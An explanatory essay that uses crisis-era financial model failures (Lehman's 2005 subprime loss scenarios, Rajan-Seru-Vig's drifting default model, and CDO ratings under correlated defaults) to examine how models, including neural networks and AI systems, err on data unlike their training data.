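# What financial model failures in crises suggest about AI systems facing unprecedented conditions

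## What it means for a model to meet unprecedented conditions

Financial models are statistical procedures that use past data to estimate unknowns, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a card payment is fraudulent, how much a portfolio might lose tomorrow, or how fast the economy will grow next year. Banks, rating agencies, investment funds and central banks act on these estimates every day, and most of the time the estimates are good enough. But several times since 2005, conditions arose that had no good parallel in the data, and many models failed. Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems also learn from past data, and people now use them for work in conditions nobody can fully foresee. How relevant the financial failures are to AI systems depends on what exactly went wrong.

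### From past records to a decision

US bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition comes from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which attributes the danger of models largely to the decisions people base on their output.

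A lender may want to know how likely an applicant is to default, or stop repaying. It has records of many thousands of old loans, showing what each borrower earned and owed on the day of application and whether that borrower later defaulted. A fitting procedure searches for the weights on income, debts and other factors that best separate defaulters from repayers in those records. The lender applies these weights to a new applicant and gets a probability of default, say 8%. A loan officer, or a program using a cut-off chosen by the lender, then grants or refuses the loan. The finance department adds up the same probabilities across all loans to decide how much money to set aside for losses.

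A fraud model works the same way, but faster. It scores a card payment by amount, place, time and type of shop, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the bank's software blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst. A forecasting model predicts next quarter's growth or inflation from past movements in employment, orders and interest rates, and a central bank committee reads the forecast before setting rates. All of these models rely on patterns in old records, and their calculations don't test whether those patterns still hold.

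### Unfamiliar inputs and changed meanings

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it receives in use.

Inputs or situations unlike those in a model's training data are usually called out of distribution. For example, a lender might fit its model on salaried employees and then start lending to delivery drivers whose income triples one month and vanishes the next. The model still returns a probability for each driver, because its formula accepts any number in the income field.

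The inputs can also stay familiar while their relation to the outcome changes, which statisticians call concept drift. In a town with one large factory, borrowers who have worked there for ten years may be the safest a lender has. Once the owners announce that they will close the factory, borrowers with the same work history are some of the riskiest.

A bank can detect unfamiliar inputs on the day they arrive by comparing new applications with old ones. This comparison won't detect concept drift, which the bank can see only from defaults, and those can take months or years to come in.

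The outcome itself may also be missing from the records. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (Brinley Codd and Gimber, 2020), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives the example of someone who has never encountered snow. They overestimate the chance of rain on a freezing day because they assign the probability of snow to outcomes they already know.

Conditions can be unprecedented for a model without being new to history. *When models fail*, a book chapter on the trade site Risk.net, puts the failures of 2007 and 2008 under "we should have seen it coming" and those of the Covid pandemic under "we could not have seen this coming". That is a fair distinction between the two sets of modellers, but it makes little difference to the models' calculations, which can only use what the modellers put into the data.

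### Why a model can grow surer as it leaves its data

One might hope that a model would at least become hesitant on unfamiliar ground. Many common models do the opposite, as a small invented example shows. Let x be the number of times an applicant has sought credit in the past year, and suppose the lender's records contain only people with x between 0 and 4. The fitted model is:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.5x

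The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability p.

| Applications in the past year (x) | Log-odds | Probability of default | Any such borrowers in the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | yes |
| 4 | −1 | 27% | yes |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | no |
| 10 | 2 | 88% | no |
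| 20 | 7 | 99.9% | no |

The model gives even odds of default at x = 6, just outside the data, and its estimate rises steadily to 99.9% at x = 20. A person with 20 applications may be desperate for cash, or may have used a comparison website that files one with every lender on its list. The lender's records contain nobody of either sort. The 99.9% comes entirely from the assumption that each further application adds 0.5 to the log-odds, however many there are. A model in which the effect stops at four applications, so that the log-odds stay at −1 from there on, fits the records exactly as well but gives the same applicant a 27% chance of default. No amount of data between 0 and 4 applications can show which model is more accurate beyond that range.

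Ordinary error bars do not help much either. If the lender's statisticians estimate the slope at 0.5, give or take 0.2, and keep the intercept fixed at −3, the probability at x = 20 ranges from 95% to nearly 100%. This range accounts for uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the relation is a line.

Neural networks can behave the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a large family of classifiers, those whose output consists of straight-line pieces joined together. Far enough from the training data, such a network is on its last straight piece. As the input moves further in almost any direction, the gaps between the class scores grow without limit, so confidence in the leading class approaches 100%. Rescaling the confidence afterwards does not fix this. The theorem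 requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are capped.

Not all models are overconfident in this way. Hein and colleagues also show that networks which work by distance from known examples give roughly equal probabilities to every class when the input is far from all of those examples. For the straight-line kind, they propose a partial remedy of training the network to be unsure about images of pure noise. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proposes treating the network's weights as uncertain instead of settling on one best value. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a "none of these" class that comes to dominate far from the data, which would give the network a class for the snow. Builders can therefore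 reduce this kind of overconfidence, and whether they have done so is a factual question about each system.

### What a good past score vouches for

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model states and how often the predicted events happen. If a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 10% chance of default and about 1,000 default, it is well calibrated at that level. If a recession comes and 2,000 default instead, it is poorly calibrated, even though the model hasn't changed. Calibration depends on both the model and the cases it is applied to, so it can worsen when the population changes.

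A confident error is a wrong output given with a high stated or implied probability of being right. Even a well-calibrated model makes some, since one in a hundred of its 99% statements should fail, so a single miss proves little. Misses are worrying when they come far more often than the stated odds imply, or when the odds were so long that one miss is enough to discredit them. The economist John Kay makes the second point about markets in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* (2015), where he argues that extreme outcomes are much more often "off-model" events than tiny probabilities coming true. His example is the Swiss franc, which lost its peg in January 2015. As Kay recounts, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs described the bank's experience as a "20-plus standard deviation" occurrence. Under a normal curve, nobody should expect such a day in the lifetime of the universe,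 so it is much easier to believe that the curve was wrong.

Modellers usually defend a model with a backtest, which compares its past forecasts with what then happened. The Federal Reserve lists backtests among the checks banks can use, along with out-of-time tests, in which modellers fit the model on data from one period and test it on another. An out-of-time test is harder to pass than a test on a random sample from the years used to fit the model, but it only shows how the model handles the kinds of change that occurred in the test period.

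Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, applies this argument to market risk in *When risk models hallucinate*, a February 2024 column for the economics site VoxEU. Financial risk cannot be observed and measured like temperature, so a model has to infer it from historical prices, nearly all of which come from ordinary days. Analysts fit the model to day-to-day movements and then use it to estimate the chance of a crash, which is the same step as going from x = 4 to x = 20. Danielsson says the risk model "hallucinates", a word borrowed from chatbots, which always supply an answer, however little they have to go on. Danielsson finds the practice surprisingly common in financial regulation, pension funds and reinsurance.

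More data from ordinary days would not solve the problem. Danielsson (2024), in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem*, argues that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand and survival on the remaining one, when they hoard cash and refuse to lend. If that is right, a crisis involves concept drift as well as a shortage of data, because the behaviour behind the prices has changed. Value-at-risk, a common risk measure, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred, so a backtest over 1,000 days should find about ten breaches. A backtest that only counts breaches would hardly show the crisis, because it treats a loss that ruins the bank the same as one that exceeds the threshold by a dollar.

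Estimates of rare events are fragile even before behaviour changes. Brinley Codd and Gimber consider the 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the United States in the 31 years to August 2001. An attack at the 95th percentile killed 3 people. Including September 2001 raises that figure to 13, still far below that month's death toll. In financial markets, Danielsson (2022) argues in *Perceived and actual risk* that model estimates of risk fall as a price bubble inflates, while the underlying risk rises.

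### Errors that do not cancel

If one model can be badly wrong, it seems natural to look for safety in numbers. Suppose N institutions each use their own model, every model's error has the same variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation, the typical size of the error), and the average correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances and N(N−1) covariances, divided by N², which comes to:

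(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

If the errors of N models each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Adding models shrinks only the second term. With N = 100 and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.10 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0). At ρ = 0.3 it is 0.554, about the same as for three independent models. Increasing N to a million would reduce it only to 0.548.

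Correlated failure means errors that several models or institutions make at the same time and in the same direction, often because they share a model, dataset, supplier or information source. The Federal Reserve therefore counts reliance on common assumptions, data or methods as part of a bank's aggregate model risk. Anyone who estimates ρ, the correlation between errors, must also rely on past data. Models whose errors differ on ordinary days may all be built on data that lacks the same bad year, in which case ρ would rise just when it matters.

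Some evidence suggests that financial models do not all fail in the same way. *Blame the models* (Danielsson, 2008) found that the most common value-at-risk models give very inconsistent forecasts, and Danielsson's site Models and Risk reports that model risk is highest when markets are in turmoil. But models can disagree and still err in the same direction. Forecast losses of 1% and 3% differ by a factor of three, yet both are much too low if the actual loss is 20%.

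The formula also leaves out how people act on its results. On Black Monday in 1987, the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6%. Official investigators said portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold automatically as prices fell, played a significant role. In 2003, a jump in volatility led banks with value-at-risk models to sell Japanese government bonds all at once. Brinley Codd and Gimber think the selling would probably not have been so correlated without wide reliance on the same models. In these cases, people's shared response to a model helps cause the loss, which is worse than if they had all just misjudged it.

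### Overrides and the claims at issue

People can override a model, which means deciding to change, ignore, suspend or replace its output. One form of override is the overlay, an amount that bank staff add to or subtract from a model's loss estimate for risks the model misses. A senior decision maker from the 2008 crisis told Danielsson, "We used the models until we didn't". The timing of an override matters a great deal. Four banks all used human judgement when the investment firm Archegos could not meet its lenders' demands for cash. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost at once and mostly avoided losses, while Nomura and Credit Suisse held long meetings and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively.

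General-purpose AI systems, such as large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), handle many kinds of task rather than one prediction. Some work as agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answering questions. US bank regulators treat these systems separately from the models described so far. The April 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a request for information about banks' use of them.

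Some economists who study financial crises do compare finance with AI. Danielsson does so in the hallucination column and in his warnings about what AI may do in a crisis. VoxEU's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025) relates AI to the main sources of systemic risk, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses the related worry about reliance on a few models. The economists write mostly about AI used within the financial system. Arguing from failed credit models to general-purpose AI in any unprecedented situation requires a larger inference, which depends on three claims that can be tested against the financial record.

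One claim is that models make confident errors in conditions their data did not cover. A case supports this only if the model gave a very low probability to what happened or a very high probability to something that didn't. Aיmerely poor forecast is not enough. A second claim is that similar models fail together. Simultaneous losses are weak evidence for this, because a large enough shock hurts everyone exposed to it. A case must also show a common cause in the models, the data or the strategies. A third claim is that human overrides limit the damage. Testing it requires comparing the results with what the model would have done if left alone, and including the overrides that made things worse.

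## Subprime mortgage loss forecasts, 2005–2007

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor credit record, such as recent missed payments. During the US housing boom of the early 2000s, lenders sold most of these loans on. Investment banks pooled them, often about 2,000 at a time, and sold investors slices of the pool's income, a practice called securitisation. Losses from defaults fell first on the lowest-rated slice and reached the top-rated slice only after wiping out the slices below it. Anyone buying a slice needed a forecast of losses on the whole pool, and analysts at the large banks published such forecasts.

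To forecast losses, analysts estimated how much a mortgage pool would lose if house prices followed a given path, and judged how likely each path was. One table from 2005 gives the loss estimates and the probabilities separately, so we can see which of them failed.

### Five scenarios and their odds

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt three years later, published loss forecasts for a pool of subprime loans made in the second half of that year. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reproduces the forecasts. The last column below shows each loss multiplied by its probability.

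| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% | 0.210% |
| (unnamed) | rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% | 0.480% |
| Base | growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.800% |
| Pessimistic | flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 1.665% |
| Meltdown | fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 0.855% |
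| All five | | 100% | | 6.010% |

Each figure in the loss column is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast that holds only if a stated condition comes true. An unconditional forecast has to allow for not knowing which condition will come true. With probabilities pᵢ and conditional losses Lᵢ, it is the weighted average:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p₅L₅ = 6.0%

Earlier subprime pools had normally lost 1 to 6%, and at that level even the lower-rated slices were profitable. The Lehman analysts wrote that the pessimistic scenario would wipe out the lowest-rated slices and that the meltdown scenario would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated ones.

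By February 2012, JPMorgan analysts put losses at about 22% on a group of deals made up largely of loans from the same half-year. That figure was still partly a forecast and covers similar loans rather than the identical pool, but it allows a rough comparison. The unconditional forecast of 6.0% was about 16 percentage points too low. Assigning the meltdown a 100% probability would have raised the forecast to 17.1%, so the prob

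abilities used account for about 11 of the 16 points.

The other 5 points could come from house prices falling further than in the meltdown scenario, or from an error in the estimated link between prices and losses. Foote and colleagues favour the first explanation. They note that prices fell further than the meltdown scenario assumed, and they consider a 22% loss consistent with the link in the table. A rough calculation supports them. Between the last two scenarios, lowering price growth by 5 points a year adds 6 points to the loss. If losses keep rising at that rate, a 22% loss corresponds to prices falling about 9% a year for three years, or about a quarter in total.

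Now suppose the analysts had given the meltdown a 50% chance and scaled down the other four scenarios in proportion. The average loss across those four is 5.43%, so the expected loss becomes:

0.5 × 17.1% + 0.5 × 5.43% = 11.3%

This is nearly double the original figure and slightly more than the loss in the scenario the analysts called pessimistic, even though the loss column hasn't changed. An investor could have accepted every conditional forecast in the table and still refused to buy.

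### Why the link held up better than the odds

The table's loss estimates for a nationwide fall in house prices were reasonably accurate, even though such a fall had no recent precedent, because the analysts built them from individual loans. For example, a hypothetical borrower buys a house for $200,000 with a $180,000 loan. The example ignores the small repayments of the first three years. If prices rise 5% a year, the house is worth about $231,500 after three years, and a borrower who then loses their job can sell, repay the loan and keep about $50,000. If prices fall 5% a year, the house is worth about $171,500, which is $8,500 less than the debt. If the borrower then loses their job, the lender will probably take the house through foreclosure and recover less from selling it.

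Loan records covered many borrowers with a lot of home equity and many with very little. An analyst could estimate how often each group defaulted, assume a fall in prices, recalculate each borrower's equity and add up the expected defaults. Analysts at JPMorgan used differences between metropolitan areas in losses on loans from 2003, and Foote and colleagues call the resulting predictions remarkably accurate. In effect, the analysts predicted a national event missing from their data by adding up household events that the data did contain. This is much safer than extrapolating from four credit applications to twenty.

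I know of no similar trick for the odds, and the structure of the data suggests why there isn't one.

 

The country has only one history of national house prices, and a million more loan records would add nothing to it. Foote and colleagues treat the probabilities in the table as the analysts' own beliefs about the housing market. This complicates the claim that models make confident errors outside their data, because the statistical work did fairly well beyond recent experience and the worst error was in the probabilities that people assigned.

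It is debatable whether a 5% chance is low enough to count as a confident error. If the meltdown occurs, it favours a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance over the Lehman analysts by ten to one, which is evidence against the analysts' forecast but far from a refutation.

The evidence against the odds goes beyond a single miss. The five scenarios imply average price growth of about 5% a year over the following three years, before inflation. A well-known calculation by the economist Robert Shiller put real growth, after inflation, at less than 1% a year from 1890 to 2004. The worst scenario was a total fall of 14%, which was smaller than the fall that actually happened. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no experience in mortgages, saw that real prices had risen 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and over 7% a year in the next five years. Returning to the old trend would take a fall of almost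 40%, and he made $15 billion by betting on a fall.

The optimism also continued after the first bad news. JPMorgan analysts published a series of house-price updates from December 2006, and they kept announcing signs of stabilisation in the titles until the following autumn. The September 2007 update was titled "Near bottom on HPA" (house-price appreciation), and the title of the next one, six weeks later, began with "UGLY!".

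Analysts at two competing banks thus made the same mistake, which gives some support to the claim that similar forecasts fail together. They probably made it because they shared a view of house prices. That view can't have been obviously wrong at the time, since academic economists disagreed about whether prices were too high.

An AI system can accurately predict what would follow from a scenario and still badly misjudge how likely the scenario is. Suppose a company asks an AI system what would happen if its main supplier failed, and gets an excellent answer. The company still has little evidence that the system gives the failure a sensible probability when it plans the company's purchases. Testers would have to check the two abilities separately, and the second is harder to check because rare events provide few outcomes to score. The Lehman table shows that good conditional answers do not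 rule out this fault, but it is not evidence that AI systems have it.

### When the same credit score came to mean something else

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that other subprime lending models failed because lenders changed how they chose borrowers, which changed the relation between borrowers' records and their defaults. This is concept drift caused by people's response to the measurements.

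Their argument starts from two kinds of information. Hard information is what a lender can document and pass on, such as a borrower's FICO score (the standard US summary of a person's credit history) or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Soft information is what a loan officer learns but can't prove to an outsider, for example that the borrower's employer is about to cut jobs. Soft information takes time and money to collect.

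A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows what selling the loans does. Suppose a share q of applicants with a given credit score are bad risks, whom a careful check would expose. The check costs c per applicant, and each bad loan costs the lender L if the lender keeps it. The lender sells a share α of its loans, at a price that depends only on hard information. Checking then pays if:

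(1 − α)qL > c

With q = 10%, L = $20,000 and c = $500, the check pays for itself only if the lender sells less than 75% of its loans. The securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

Suppose also that good risks default 8% of the time and bad risks 60%. While lenders check, they lend only to the good risks, and 8% of borrowers with this score default. Once they stop checking, they lend to both groups, and the default rate rises to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 60% = 13.2%. The hard information has not changed, so a model fitted in the earlier period still predicts 8%.

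To test this on real loans, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 267,500 securitised subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was relatively low. The model estimated the log-odds that a borrower would default within two years, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and documentation level. They then applied the model, without refitting it, to each later year's loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the average errors they report.

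| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Predicted defaults were lower in 2006 than in 2001, but actual defaults had doubled. Borrowers' average credit score rose from 611 to 636 over the same years, and in the model, a higher score lowers the predicted risk.

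Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on loans with little documentation to check whether the growing errors only meant that the model was poor to begin with. They fitted the model on loans from before 1999 and predicted defaults for 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 but 1.8 points in 2000, so the early period was not perfectly stable.

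Interest rates provide more direct evidence that lenders were using less soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that better credit scores could produce the same pattern, but better scores should not make a default model's errors grow.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (2015) argues that lenders gain by making loans that look good on the characteristics they report to investors, even when unreported facts point to a worse borrower. The economist Robert Lucas had made the general argument in 1976 that a relation estimated from past behaviour can break down when people have reason to behave differently. More data does not necessarily help, because a longer history may mix loans from before and after lenders' behaviour changed.

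### Beliefs, a changed relation or bad incentives

The loss forecasts could have failed because forecasters were wrong about house prices or because the relation between credit records and default changed. Running a default model with the actual later prices comes close to separating these explanations. The model should make no systematic error if the only problem was that nobody foresaw the fall in prices, but errors should remain if the relation changed.

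Rajan and colleagues first refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, which cut the average error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points. They then added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. This cut the error to 6.1 points. For 2005 loans, the same steps cut the error from 14.7 to 8.3 and then to 4.9 points.

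House prices therefore explain a large part of the error, but not all of it. They may also explain some of the remainder, because the model was fitted mainly to years of rising prices, so applying it to a fall was an extrapolation, and because a state average hides the worst-hit towns. Rajan and colleagues also accept that securitisation and falling prices may have made each other's effects worse.

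The loans of 2001 to 2004 are better evidence for a changed relation. House prices rose for two years after those loans were made, yet the frozen model underpredicted defaults by 4 to 8 points, and adding house prices made little difference. It is less certain that the loss of soft information caused the change. If it did, the errors should be larger for loans with little documentation, where a loan officer's own checks matter most. With yearly refitting, the errors for these loans were no larger in 2001 and 2002, but were 1.0 point larger in 2003 and 10.3 points larger in 2006. The study also has no data on how much each lender securitised, so it relies on a market-wide trend, and other things changed over those years too.

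Rajan and colleagues tested two rival explanations. One was that cheaper funding had simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Interest rates should then have come to vary more among borrowers with the same credit score, but they came to vary less. The other was that borrowers had been inflating their scores. Those scores should then have dropped soon after the loan, especially among low scorers, but such drops were more common among high scorers.

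The third explanation, bad incentives, has two quite different versions. In the popular one, industry insiders knowingly sold bad loans to investors who didn't understand them. Foote and colleagues argue against this by pointing to who lost money. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans, and Citigroup alone had lost $42.9 billion. Executives at Bear Stearns, a bank involved in every stage of the business, had put their own money into its failing mortgage funds. Investors also knew what they were buying, since issuers labelled each loan with a code showing whether anybody had verified the borrower's income and assets.

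These facts are hard to reconcile with deliberate fraud on outsiders, but they are consistent with the other explanation, that lenders stopped making checks that were no longer profitable. A bank can relax its lending standards while believing that rising house prices will cover the defaults. In Rajan and colleagues' theory, investors even anticipate the missing checks and pay less for the loans.

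Foote and colleagues reply that selling loans was nothing new. Companies that made mortgages to sell them had nearly 60% of the market by 1995, and a journalist was warning about careless lending for resale in 1990. They argue that investors came to believe house prices would keep rising, and so became willing to buy loans that nobody had checked. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) offers a theory of how such beliefs form, in which people give too much weight to outcomes that recent news has made more likely and so neglect other risks. The theory is about credit booms in general and doesn't show what investors were thinking in 2005.

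The two accounts are more compatible than their different emphases suggest. If a lender expects the house to be worth more than the loan, it expects to lose little from a default. L in the inequality above is then small, so the check isn't worth the money even for a lender that keeps every loan. Optimism about prices could therefore have helped change the relation between credit scores and default. I think wrong beliefs about prices were the larger cause of the losses on 2005 and 2006 loans, while the changed relation better explains the smaller errors before prices fell.

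## Credit ratings of mortgage securities and the analysts' adjustments

Readers of the Lehman forecasts could see the scenarios behind them, but many investors relied instead on credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to debts according to how likely the borrower is to repay. The main agencies were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Their top grade is AAA. Grades down to BBB− count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

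*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates for corporate bonds, which give a AAA bond a 0.19% chance of default over ten years and a BBB− bond a 7.26% chance. The paper also covers structured products, which are pooled and sliced debts like the mortgage securities in the previous section. It reports that roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate issues.

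A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a structured product of this kind. Its issuer buys a pool of debts, such as corporate bonds or slices of mortgage pools, and sells investors claims, called tranches, on the income. As with the mortgage pools, the junior tranche takes losses first, the middle (mezzanine) tranche next and the senior tranche last.

### How two risky bonds make a safer one

Coval and colleagues start with two bonds that each pay $1, or nothing if they default, which happens with probability p = 10%. A banker pools them and issues two tranches of $1. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. The chance that both default depends on p and on the correlation ρ between the two defaults:

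P(both default) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Default correlation (ρ) | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Each row adds up to 20% because correlation doesn't change how many bonds default on average. It only changes how often they default together, and so which investor bears the loss. The senior tranche is ten times safer than either bond if the defaults are independent, but no safer if they always coincide.

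The rating agencies had built their expertise by assessing borrowers one at a time, which does not require an estimate of default correlation (ρ). To rate a CDO, they had to estimate how likely the debts in the pool were to default together, and errors in that estimate did the most harm to the tranches that investors bought for safety.

### Pooling the tranches again

Bankers also built CDOs, known as CDO-squared, out of the tranches of earlier deals. According to Moody's figures, other structured products backed 2.6% of CDOs in 1998 and 55% in 2006. A CDO made from slices of mortgage pools is in effect a CDO-squared, because the loans have already been pooled and sliced once.

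A three-bond example shows what the second round does to an error. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the middle tranche fails if at least two bonds default, which has probability:

f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose a banker combines the middle tranches of three separate pools and slices the combined pool into new tranches. The new middle tranche fails if at least two of the old ones do, so its probability of failure is f(f(p)).

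| Default probability of each bond | Middle tranche, first round | Middle tranche, second round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| 15% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 3.0% |

If an agency puts the bonds' default probability at 10% when it is 20%, its estimate is too low by a factor of two for the bonds, almost four for the first tranche and thirteen for the second. When the default probability p of the underlying assets is small, the tranche's default probability is close to 3p², so each round of slicing roughly squares that factor.

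Coval and colleagues run a more realistic simulation. They create 40 pools of 100 bonds, give each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and assume that investors recover half the face value after a default. The correlation is 0.20 within a pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbs the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. They then combine the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divide it at the same points. The table shows the resulting ratings, without plus and minus signs, when one assumption changes and the other stays fixed.

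| Tranche | Baseline | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | below the scale | below the scale | B | C |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

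Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would leave the underlying bonds in the BB range, so an error of that size is small in ordinary bond rating. But the same increase would lower the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half of its expected payoff and fall below the lowest rating.

When the default probability doubles, the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO loses its AAA rating, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. The downgrade occurs mainly because the agencies fit ten grades into annual default rates between 0.02% and 0.75%. The serious fragility appears in the second round of securitization, when tranches of CDOs are pooled and divided into new tranches. The simulation understates even this fragility, because it assumes that defaults in separate pools are independent, whereas American mortgage pools all depend on American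 house prices.

### What the agencies assumed

Analysts usually estimated losses on a pool with a Gaussian copula, a model that draws a random number for each debt from a bell curve, with a chosen correlation between the numbers. A debt defaults if its number falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match the debt's default probability. The computer repeats the draw many times and records the pool's loss each time.

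A 2012 draft of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, describes a simpler method that Moody's used for many CDOs. Moody's analysts replaced the actual pool with a smaller number of imaginary independent debts. They called this number the "diversity score" and used the binomial distribution to calculate the chance of each number of defaults. If each debt has a 5% chance of default, the chance that at least a fifth of them default is 1.6% with a score of 20 and 8.6% with a score of 10.

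Both methods require an estimate of how closely the debts move together. The agencies had little data for estimating this for mortgage securities, so they relied largely on judgement. When S&P introduced its CDO software in November 2001, it set the correlation between securities backed by the same type of loan at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry.

That was probably far too low. A company can fail through bad luck of its own, but a slice of a mortgage pool spreads such bad luck over many households, so one borrower's divorce or lost job hardly affects it. It would take something that hits many borrowers at once, such as a national fall in house prices, to wipe out the slice, and that would hit the other slices too.

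The default probabilities had a similar weakness. Records of subprime lending began in the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. Coval and colleagues quote an investment manager's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff reportedly said their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year. They said it would start to break down if prices stayed flat, and would break down completely if prices fell 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. Lehman's meltdown scenario had been a fall of 5% a year.

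The ratings then collapsed. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA-rated tranches of CDOs backed by such securities in 2007, and 27 of them were junk by the following summer. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) counts 36,346 downgrades of structured products by Moody's in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. A downgrade is a revised opinion, not a default. The 27 tranches also depended on one housing market, so their fall is closer to one piece of bad luck than to 27. But a AAA rating implies that such bad luck is extremely rare, and the agencies had no data that could support this for mortgage securities, which makes their ratings a clearer confident error than Lehman's 5%.

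### One rating in many portfolios

Investors who would not have agreed on a forecast of house prices could all end up relying on the same one, because it was built into the credit ratings. Regulation encouraged this reliance on ratings. Banks needed only half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones, and many fund managers could buy little or nothing below investment grade. A slightly higher yield on a AAA security could therefore attract a lot of money from otherwise very different institutions.

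Many of them did no separate analysis. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people in the CDO business for *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014). When asked which correlation model his or her firm had used, a senior figure at a manager of mortgage CDOs gave a blank stare. The firm had none. Anyone could download S&P's software and check whether a planned deal would earn a large enough AAA tranche.

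Free access to the software also let people game it. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to search for the highest-yielding pool that would still get the desired ratings. If the model treated two securities as equally safe, but one paid 1% more because traders thought it riskier, the program would choose that one. The pools therefore filled up with the debts whose risk the model understated most. Errors that were harmless on a random selection of debts could make the model badly wrong about a pool that somebody had designed around it.

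The finished CDOs were also very similar. In the mortgage CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, about 70% of the assets were securities backed by home loans, another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing, and about three quarters of the mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. They argue that because of this uniformity, any mistake in a rating model recurred in all the deals that issuers built with that model.

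By early 2009, CDOs of this type accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion in crisis write-downs that Benmelech and Dlugosz tabulate. Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion, Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $21.9 billion. The record of how shared ratings led firms to buy the same kind of security is stronger evidence of a common cause than these losses are.

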